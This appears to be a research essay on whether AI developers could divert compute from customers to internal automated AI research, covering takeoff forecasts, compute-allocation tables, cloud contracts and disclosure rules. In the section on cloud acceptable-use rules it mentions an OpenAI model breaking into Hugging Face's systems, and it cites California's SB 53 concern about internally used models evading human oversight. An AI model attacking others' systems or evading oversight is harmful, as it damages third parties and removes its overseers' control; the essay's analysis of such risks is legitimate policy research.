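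Correcting for labour's share of research has the opposite effect. If people make up only a third of research input, quadrupling their productivity raises total input by a factor of about 1.6, or 3 percent per point. The feedback is then too weak to reach even the lower threshold. The feedback has probably strengthened since, though, because the 9 percent is an average that includes a period when coding agents were much less useful.

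Google DeepMind has published the most direct evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating, and it found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

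In a November interview, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). Kavukcuoglu was judging what caused the gains and gave no new measurement of speed. Both statements could be true. If discoveries are getting harder, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI could be supplying much of it. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind. The index is the better evidence on compounding, because a self-sustaining acceleration should eventually bend it upwards.

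OpenAI's figures on its researchers' agents rose much faster, but they measure spending and running time, which are inputs to research. The company said overall progress would probably lag behind these figures. The 2026 evidence shows rapid automation but no clear sign yet that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### Learning from customers

Customers also give developers real problems for their models to practise on. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models get good at what they can practise, and that they can practise most kinds of work only in the real world. Software is an exception because the code that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text consists of descriptions and advice. As Reed puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive records how founders raise money from investors.

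Reed doubts that better algorithms could get around this. Even a model that learns from far fewer examples needs some relevant ones. Simulations can reward the wrong thing. For example, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a software benchmark. Simulations also lack the preferences that people reveal only when they decide what to buy. Researchers could try to build a model that learns on the job, but they would still need varied, real tasks to find out which learning method worked.

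If Reed is right, a developer that cut off its customers would lose some of the information it needs to improve its models. It might keep raising its benchmark scores without noticing that the models were getting no better at anything else.

The best reply is that the feedback loop needs only skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Developers already have plenty of material for practising AI research, including their own code and experiment records, and agents can test many changes directly. A month without customers would hardly interrupt this practice. Progress in the narrow capabilities might also improve the broad ones, for example if agents discovered how to make models learn quickly from a few real examples.

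This reply works well for a short shutdown meant to speed up research. It gives much less support to the claim Reed is mainly attacking, that a developer could isolate itself for a year and emerge with a model that is superhuman at everything. A developer worried about losing touch could keep serving a small, varied group of customers. If the developer mostly needs new kinds of problems, a few percent of its usual traffic might provide many of them and still leave nearly all the chips free for research.

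AI researchers disagree about how far the feedback could go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

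Ten interviewees described a direct trade-off between using scarce compute for customers and for internal research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep the models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The main counterargument, that companies need revenue and investors, also came up in ten interviews.

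In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the recent progress first-hand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, so they may not be typical. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that developers reported in 2026.

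## What do scenario forecasts assume?

The best-known forecasts of automated AI research include little about customers. Some count the AI researchers that a future fleet of chips could run without accounting for the chips' other users. The most detailed forecast divides up a single developer's compute, with customers' share shrinking as the fleet grows. None of the forecasts compared here has a developer closing its products to free chips for research, but their numbers still give an idea of how much that could add.

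### Forecasts without customers

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, including hardware and software research, and that research makes effective compute grow faster. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the main result is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

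That result depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do the last tasks than to do the first 20 percent of tasks. The gap could be very large. Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-4's training at about 10^24 operations and cites a median estimate of 10^35 for human-level AI.

In Davidson's model, investors pay for more chips, and they spend far more once AI has automated about 6 percent of cognitive work. Moving chips from customers to research would add little, because under the default settings, training a human-level system takes about ten trillion times as much compute as running one for a working year. Any developer with enough compute for the training could already run more AI researchers than it could use.

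Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* relied much more on inference hardware. He expected fleets of tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, and reached his figure of up to 100 million researcher-equivalents by imagining automated researchers running on them. He did not divide the chips between customers, experiments and agents. He accepted that experiment compute would be scarce, but thought that so many researchers would use it far more efficiently and fit about a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. If customers kept half the chips, there would still be 50 million researchers, and the shortage of experiment compute would limit them about as much as it would limit 100 million.

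### The allocation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional developer, OpenBrain, that automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. Dean estimated how the leading company would divide its chips among different uses during that period, and called the estimate "a best guess not an informed forecast".

The calculation starts with the world's supply of AI chips, which Dean expected to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The leading company's share of that supply grows about 1.5-fold a year, so its own fleet grows by:

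2.25 × 1.5 = about 3.4 times a year

Dean then gave each use a percentage of the fleet. Multiplying each percentage by the size of the fleet gives the number of chips in that use.

| Use | 2026 average (H100-equivalents) | Last quarter of 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1.6 million (40%) | 3.0 million (20%) | 1.9 times |
| Generating training data | 0.8 million (20%) | 3.3 million (22%) | 4.1 times |
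| Experiments | 0.24 million (6%) | 5.25 million (35%) | 22 times |
| Research agents | 0.16 million (4%) | 0.9 million (6%) | 5.6 times |
| Customers | 1.12 million (28%) | 1.95 million (13%) | 1.7 times |
| Monitoring | 0.08 million (2%) | 0.6 million (4%) | 7.5 times |
| Whole fleet | 4 million | 15 million | 3.75 times |

The share of OpenBrain's chips that serves customers falls by more than half, but the number serving them ends up 70 percent higher than in 2026. OpenBrain changes the split mainly by assigning new chips to research, as Anthropic has recently done. Of the 11 million chips it adds, almost half go to experiments and only about 8 percent to customers. The number serving customers falls only once, from 2.16 million in the third quarter of 2027 to 1.95 million in the fourth. The share used for training runs falls by 20 percentage points, compared with 15 for customers.

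Dean expected the share of OpenBrain's compute used to serve customers to shrink because the company would delay releasing its best models, which would be more valuable internally. In the forecast, research agents never get more than 6 percent of the company's compute. By 2027 OpenBrain has plenty of these agents but too few chips for their experiments, so running more agents would make the shortage worse.

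The research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it, averages 4 in the first quarter of 2027, 10 in the second, 50 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth. Most of this 500-fold rise comes from the assumption that the agents improve from superhuman coders to superhuman researchers and then to superintelligence. Compute explains little of it, since experiment compute grows 5.4-fold between the first quarter and the last, and the agents' total output, in tokens per second, grows 3.7-fold.

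### Limits on what more agents can do

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has since replaced the scenario's forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which treats coding and research taste separately. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding lets a developer prepare experiments faster, but this helps less and less as experiment compute runs short. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so AI can keep improving itself quickly if its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

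The growth of a developer's compute is a fixed input to the model, so the model doesn't cover whether customers or researchers should get the chips. Redirecting inference capacity to research would probably help most just after AI has automated coding, when experiments are ready to run and AI agents' research taste isn't yet good enough to make up for a lack of chips.

The AI Futures Model's dates are very sensitive to assumptions unrelated to compute allocation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them can move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each successive doubling in the length of tasks AI can do gets easier or harder.

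METR's own model has eight parameters. In it, software efficiency S improves at a rate of:

(L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly discoveries get harder. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do 90 percent of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. METR assumes that these people are always slower than the AI, so the amount of AI labour doesn't affect the result. In this model, a developer that redirected all the chips serving its customers would gain only by using them for experiments and training, not by running more agents.

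### Moving compute towards customers

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed the reverse of redirection in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want developers to slow AI progress by limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, which includes experiments, training, data generation and the internal agents that support them. In their illustration, a developer cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 percent.

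Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their estimate can also be used to roughly calculate the benefit of redirection. The cap would cut research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent, a factor of about 4.3. If research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.7, as Douglas's guess implied, research would be about 2.8 times slower. A 12-month delay then implies that the same work would take about seven months without the cap. Redirecting the 19 percent of compute that serves customers would increase research compute by 30 percent, make research 1.2 times as fast and save about one of those seven months. This calculation ignores fleet growth and any feedback from better agents, but it suggests that a developer with so few chips serving customers would lose much more from a cap than it would gain by redirecting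 those chips to research.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a more extreme option, in which a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring developers to use all their compute for inference.

Another way to slow research is to make developers use older models for it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours compute caps over this kind of delay, partly because caps work immediately. But if *AI 2027* is right that better agents drive most of the acceleration, delaying the use of new models would act on the main cause.

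In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a regulator can take extra compute for safety research directly from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when AI reaches each level of capability. Moving the compute early cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. A developer that redirected its inference chips to safety research could therefore make AI safer without speeding up capability gains, provided that the safety work didn't also improve capabilities.

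### What customers contribute to each forecast

The table compares the forecasts. A dash means that there is no headline figure.

| Forecast | Fleet (H100-equivalents unless stated) | Customers | Experiments | Training and data | Internal agents | AI researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | — | — | — | — | — | — | From 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years |
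| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Tens of millions of GPUs in 2027 | — | — | — | — | Up to 100 million human-equivalents | Research about 10 times as fast |
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 7 million | 20% | 14% | 57% | 6% | 300,000 at 230 tokens a second | Research 4 times as fast |
| Dean, last quarter of 2027 | 15 million | 13% | 35% | 42% | 6% | 600,000 at 430 tokens a second | Research 2,000 times as fast |
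| AI Futures Project, 2025 | — | — | — | — | — | — | Coding fully automated in 2032 |
| METR, 2026 | — | — | — | — | — | Number has no effect | 99% of AI research automated in about 2032 |
| Inference Magazine | — | 60% | 10% | 30% | None at first | None until their ideas beat the best humans' | Compute limits research |
| Larsen and Dean, 2026 illustration | — | 19% | 64% for all capabilities research | Included in the 64% | Included in the 64% | — | A 15% cap delays an explosion by a year |

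Dean's is the only forecast of very fast research that specifies how many chips customers lose. If customers kept the number of chips they already had, almost nothing would change, because they would need only 210,000 more in the last quarter of 2027, or 1.4 percent of the fleet.

The effect would be larger if customers kept their 2026 share of 28 percent and experiments gave up the difference. In the first quarter of 2027, experiments would fall from 14 to 6 percent of the fleet. By Douglas's rule of thumb, research would be about 45 percent slower, running at roughly twice the normal speed instead of four times. In the last quarter, experiments would fall from 35 to 20 percent and research would be about a third slower, which makes little practical difference when the speed multiplier is 2,000.

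A complete shutdown of commercial inference would also do more at the beginning, multiplying experiment compute by 2.4 in the first quarter and by less than 1.4 in the last. On Dean's assumptions, a developer that wanted to use redirection to start an intelligence explosion would do it early, while serving customers still took more chips than experiments. By the time AI could do all the research, most of the fleet would already be used for research.

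*AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's fleet grows quickly. If the fleet had stayed at 4 million chips, OpenBrain could not have used 5.25 million for experiments, even with every chip assigned to them. Epoch AI expects the growth of training compute to slow, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before paying for the next one. With slower growth, any forecast like *AI 2027* would depend more on how much capacity the company diverted from customers.

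### The compute forecasts against events

Dean's forecast for the size of fleets has held up well. Events have differed more from the forecast in how developers use their chips.

| Measure | Dean's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World supply, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, about 16 million operating |
| Leading company's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million | About 900,000 at OpenAI |
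| Leading company's average fleet, 2026 | 4 million | About 3 million at OpenAI |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion committed by OpenAI |
| Customers' share, 2025 | 30% | 36–52% at OpenAI, 40% at Anthropic |
| Customers' share, 2026 | 28% | About 28% at OpenAI (projected), 27% at Anthropic in the first half |
| Research agents' share, 2026 | 4% | At least 0.7% at OpenAI in August, if it had 1,000 research staff |

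The world figures come from Epoch AI, which assumes that chips enter use about three months after they are sold. The 2025 average for OpenAI assumes steady growth between Epoch's estimates for the start and end of the year. The 2026 average is less certain because it is calculated from the $50 billion that Epoch AI reports, assuming a rental price of $1.95 an hour.

At one doubling a month, the agents' share would grow from 0.7 percent to Dean's 4 percent in about two and a half months, so it might have reached that level by November. The growth is the more serious challenge to the forecast, because Dean expected the share to level off at 6 percent.

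A bigger problem is Dean's assumption that OpenAI used 40 percent of its compute for training runs in 2024 and only 4 percent for experiments. Denain and Wu's estimate implies that the final runs for released models took only about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. Even after allowing for failed and unreleased training runs, experiments probably took far more than 4 percent.

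In *AI 2027*, the fictional developer OpenBrain increases its experiment compute 22-fold. A real developer could not match that if experiments already had 30 percent of its fleet in 2026. Raising their share to 35 percent while the fleet grew 3.75-fold would give only 4.4 times as much experiment compute. Much of the shift that *AI 2027* places in 2027 may have happened before the story begins.

Developers don't publish enough to show how they split compute between commercial inference and internal research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that they regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. This would make forecasts of the split much easier to test.

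The older forecasts had mixed success. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would become able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have improved faster than the model assumed, and updating it with newer data moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Aschenbrenner's forecast of tens of millions of GPUs looks realistic for the whole industry in 2027 but too high for a single company, since OpenAI had only 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

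### Research speed and the revised dates

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved, on average, at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this to about 75 percent after seeing data up to July. Progress varied widely between measures. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' estimate, AI had sped up developers' work by only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. Revenue was at 80 percent of the forecast and later overtook it.

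By November, AI also seemed to be speeding up progress more than *AI 2027* had forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8), which they place five months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast.

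That is a large reversal in nine months, and other evidence supports it only in part. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. On 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced changes that would have taken an experienced engineer over 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Language models estimated those times, and Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Anthropic may be moving faster than Google DeepMind, but one estimate with such a wide range isn't enough to establish that.

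The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the single most likely year for its writers, but their median dates were later. The December 2025 model moved the median for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, the project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

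Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in August after considering revenue and the speed-up in coding as evidence (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace every human researcher at a leading company would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The METR report influenced them most.

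Their methods give quite different dates for that milestone. Extrapolating from staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gives mid-2028, while the AI Futures Model gives February 2027 if AI's current speed-up really is 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. Given a miss that large, whether METR measured Anthropic's speed correctly matters more than the choice between early 2027 and mid-2028.

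## Would contracts and laws allow a withdrawal from customers?

A developer could lawfully stop serving most of its customers, although it might have to give them a month or two of notice. Its suppliers are a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and cloud companies control some of the machines that run their models. Everyone would notice a complete shutdown, but a developer could lawfully keep a smaller or shorter shift towards research private for months.

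### Who controls the chips

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get their capacity from parent companies that own chips. Executives can decide within the group to redirect that capacity if the parent hasn't promised the chips to someone else. Google can't give its own researchers the chips it rents to Anthropic until the rental contract allows it.

When OpenAI or Anthropic rents chips directly, the cloud company owns the hardware and the developer chooses what runs on it. Moving one of those chips from a chatbot to an experiment doesn't change who owns it or who pays for it.

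Cloud companies also sell customers access to developers' models, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. The customer signs a contract with Amazon, pays Amazon and sends its requests to machines that Amazon manages. Anthropic supplies the model but isn't a party to that contract, and it may have no practical way to reassign those machines. Epoch AI estimates that sales through cloud companies used 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025, so Anthropic may have been unable to redirect roughly a quarter of its serving compute.

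OpenAI has even less claim to the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't pay for them, and since April 2026 it has received no share of what Microsoft earns from them. These chips could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

Ownership of AI chips is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer that lost one of these companies as a supplier after a dispute would have few others large enough to replace it.

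### Paying for chips either way

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are mostly take-or-pay, so it pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses that capacity. The minimums below come from the company's amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

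| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a breach by Microsoft, or for any part of the capacity it hasn't delivered |
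| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, once an initial period ends |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to cancel, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

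Take-or-pay terms don't prevent redirection, and in one way they make it easier. A developer that turns away its customers keeps the same chips and can use them for research at no extra rent, but it has to find the rent money elsewhere. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 average $5.8 billion a month. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would cover those commitments for almost 23 months if it had no salaries or other bills to pay. A thirty-day shutdown wouldn't bring it close to default.

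A shutdown could still cost Anthropic some of its financing. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030, with access partly tied to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic has exceeded the targets so far. A month without sales would lower the twelve-month total for the following year, and Google could defer the money if that total fell below a target.

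### When a supplier wants its chips back

SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic were worth $1.25 billion a month in May. Further deals will raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Both companies must now wait until initial periods end in January and March 2027 before giving 90 days' notice to terminate. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the first agreement could therefore end by early April and the second by the end of May.

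At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the average yearly minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. SpaceX could exercise its right to cancel and give chips that serve Anthropic's customers to the researchers working on Grok.

Losing SpaceX's capacity could severely affect Anthropic. SpaceX's largest outside customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That closely matches Anthropic's spending on short-term compute, which made up about half of its compute bill that quarter. Neither company's filing confirms that the two figures refer to the same money. If they do, SpaceX will soon have the right to withdraw all of that short-term compute.

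Anthropic also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. The three companies compete with Anthropic, but they also own shares in it and use its models in their products, so they have reasons to keep it supplied. They would find it easier to delay new capacity than to reclaim what Anthropic already uses. Delays can also happen without hostility. Microsoft told investors in October that some GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

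The Anthropic Direct leases should give the company more control, because a rival cloud company will have less say over what happens in the buildings. Rent under the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion.

### What OpenAI owes Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI last announced changes to their partnership on April 27, 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The April revision was still the latest one mentioned in August in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026).

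According to Microsoft's summary of the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support them. OpenAI may also serve its products through any other cloud. Nothing in the summary obliges OpenAI to keep an existing product running.

Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, although the licence is no longer exclusive. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT and its API, Microsoft could presumably keep selling the models to its own customers. OpenAI could then use its own chips for other work, and businesses that depend on its models could move to Azure if Microsoft had enough capacity. OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement to withdraw its models from the market completely.

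Microsoft would lose money if OpenAI stopped selling. OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) puts the share at a fifth. At OpenAI's August revenue rate of over $40 billion a year, that is more than $650 million a month until the payments reach the cap. The summary includes no minimum payment, so Microsoft would probably receive no revenue share for a month in which OpenAI had no revenue.

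Cloud rent from OpenAI matters more to Microsoft than its share of OpenAI's revenue, and redirection wouldn't reduce that rent. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and it would need Azure's chips for research as much as for customers. 陆 reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, perhaps 70 percent of its AI revenue. Because Microsoft relies so heavily on OpenAI's business, it is unlikely to cut OpenAI off over a month's lost revenue share.

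### Limits on how developers use rented chips

Published accounts of the large cloud contracts cover prices, quantities, dates and cancellation, but none describes a rule that reserves chips for serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already use rented chips for training and experiments, so their suppliers accept research as a normal use. However, companies keep many terms confidential, and a contract could limit how a particular site is used or restrict changes to its network.

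Cloud companies' acceptable-use rules are more likely to cause trouble. They typically forbid attacks on other people's systems, such as the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July. A developer running hundreds of thousands of research agents would be responsible for what they did. If they broke the rules, a supplier could suspend the machines involved, which would interrupt the research just as the developer was trying to expand it.

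### What customers could claim

Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending, and most have limited rights in return. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to $10.8 billion of future revenue, which is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

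A customer's right to leave doesn't automatically give the developer the same right. The standard commercial terms Anthropic published in 2025 let either side end the agreement without a reason, but required Anthropic to give 30 days' notice. Anthropic also promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI's consumer terms let it discontinue a service if it gave advance notice and refunded customers for any prepaid service they hadn't used.

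Some terms let a provider act faster, but only for particular reasons. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, let the company end access "at any time at its sole discretion" if it believes there is misuse. Wanting more capacity for research wouldn't meet that condition.

An easier way to withdraw capacity is to lower rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a minute. Developers generally keep the right to change these limits, so they could halve them for ordinary customers without ending any contracts. Paying subscribers would have a stronger complaint if the service became much worse than the one they had bought, especially under European consumer law, but a refund for the month would usually settle it.

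Customers who reserve capacity have stronger protection. OpenAI's Scale Tier, for instance, has sold a fixed number of tokens per minute in advance, with a promise of 99.9 percent uptime. Large customers also negotiate their own contracts. Anthropic had about 250 customers spending more than $10 million a year as of September 2026, according to Rijo. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with fixed minimum spending. These deals make its revenue more certain but leave it less free to withdraw capacity.

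Government contracts are also harder to leave. Under the standard US federal terms for commercial services, the government can cancel for its own convenience, but the supplier has no matching right. If a supplier stopped work, the agency could end the contract for cause, claim its losses and record the failure for other agencies to see when choosing suppliers. Officials might also have powers to compel service in an emergency. The simplest solution for the developer would be to keep serving government customers, who probably use a small part of the fleet.

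### The price of a month's outage

When a cloud service fails to meet its uptime promise, the usual remedy is a service credit, which is a discount on future bills calculated as a percentage of the bill for the month of the failure. Under Amazon's published terms for Bedrock in 2025, the credit was 10 percent if uptime fell below 99.9 percent, 25 percent below 99 percent and 100 percent below 95 percent. In a thirty-day month, the service could be down for 43 minutes before any credit applied, and for 36 hours before the full credit applied.

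Suppose a developer offered these terms and shut down for the whole month. Uptime would be zero, so every customer would qualify for the full credit:

credit = 100% × that month's bill

A business that pays only for the tokens it uses would have used none, so its bill and its credit would both be zero, even if it normally spent $1 million a month. A business that had reserved $1 million of capacity would get a $1 million credit. Microsoft's published terms for OpenAI models on Azure capped the credit at 25 percent, which would reduce it to $250,000.

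The same calculation gives a rough total for Anthropic. If customers were due to pay the $10.8 billion evenly over two years, a month's share would be:

$10.8 billion ÷ 24 = $450 million

Full credits would therefore cost at most about $450 million, or $113 million at Microsoft's lower rate. Even the larger amount is 8 percent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. The two-year period is an assumption, and a shorter one would raise the cost, but the credits are small compared with the sales Anthropic would lose.

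Developers might owe customers more than credits. They write uptime promises for accidents, and a customer with a fixed contract could argue that a deliberate shutdown is a refusal to perform the contract at all. The customer could then claim damages, such as the extra cost of buying the same service from a competitor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have capped most claims at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

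Courts might well uphold such a cap even for a deliberate breach. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that companies can't use a contract to limit their liability for deliberate wrongs that the law forbids independently of the contract. The court said a contract can still limit damages for a breach that violates no other legal duty. A developer that openly stopped its service and refunded its customers would therefore be in a far better position than one that lied to them about a technical fault.

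Proper notice would avoid most of these claims. A developer that told its pay-as-you-go customers on January 1 that their service would end on January 31 would owe them very little. Its competitors, suppliers and regulators would also learn of the withdrawal in advance, and its customers would have a month to sign up elsewhere.

### What investors would learn

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). SpaceX had listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory have been public for years. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but said it might wait, because some things it wanted to do, which it didn't specify, were "likely easier as a private company".

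US securities law requires a listed company to announce only some important events soon after they happen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a report within four business days for events such as ending a major contract outside the ordinary course of business or adopting a plan to close an operation at a material cost. Moving chips from customers to research isn't on the list. Nasdaq's rules are broader and require prompt disclosure of material information, except in unusual circumstances. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and closing the main product for a month would easily qualify.

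If Anthropic moved a tenth of its serving compute to research by tightening rate limits, it could reasonably treat this as ordinary management and might not announce it. The change would eventually affect its accounts, because the company reports the cost of serving customers separately from research. But if a thirty-day shift began on January 1, the quarterly report covering it might not be due until mid-May, more than three months after the shift ended. A change that small might also be hard to spot in the quarter's totals.

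A company also can't make misleading statements to investors. If executives forecast strong sales while planning to shut down the service, shareholders could sue. Prospectuses carry stricter liability, including for leaving out important facts. Anthropic has warned investors about its general direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. That warning would protect Anthropic less if it had already decided on a specific shutdown but described it as only a possibility.

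Shareholders would find it hard to block a decision to withdraw service from customers. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, rarely overrule directors who act in good faith and with reasonable care. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite that purpose to defend a costly shutdown for safety research, but the defence would be weaker if the company were racing to build a more powerful model. People harmed by the shutdown couldn't sue directors for failing to balance these interests, because Delaware reserves such claims for shareholders with a large enough stake.

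### What regulators would learn

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses AI developers' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

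The law doesn't require a developer to disclose how many chips it uses for research. A developer reporting every three months could start and finish a thirty-day redirection between two summaries. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but running an unusually large number of research agents doesn't count as one.

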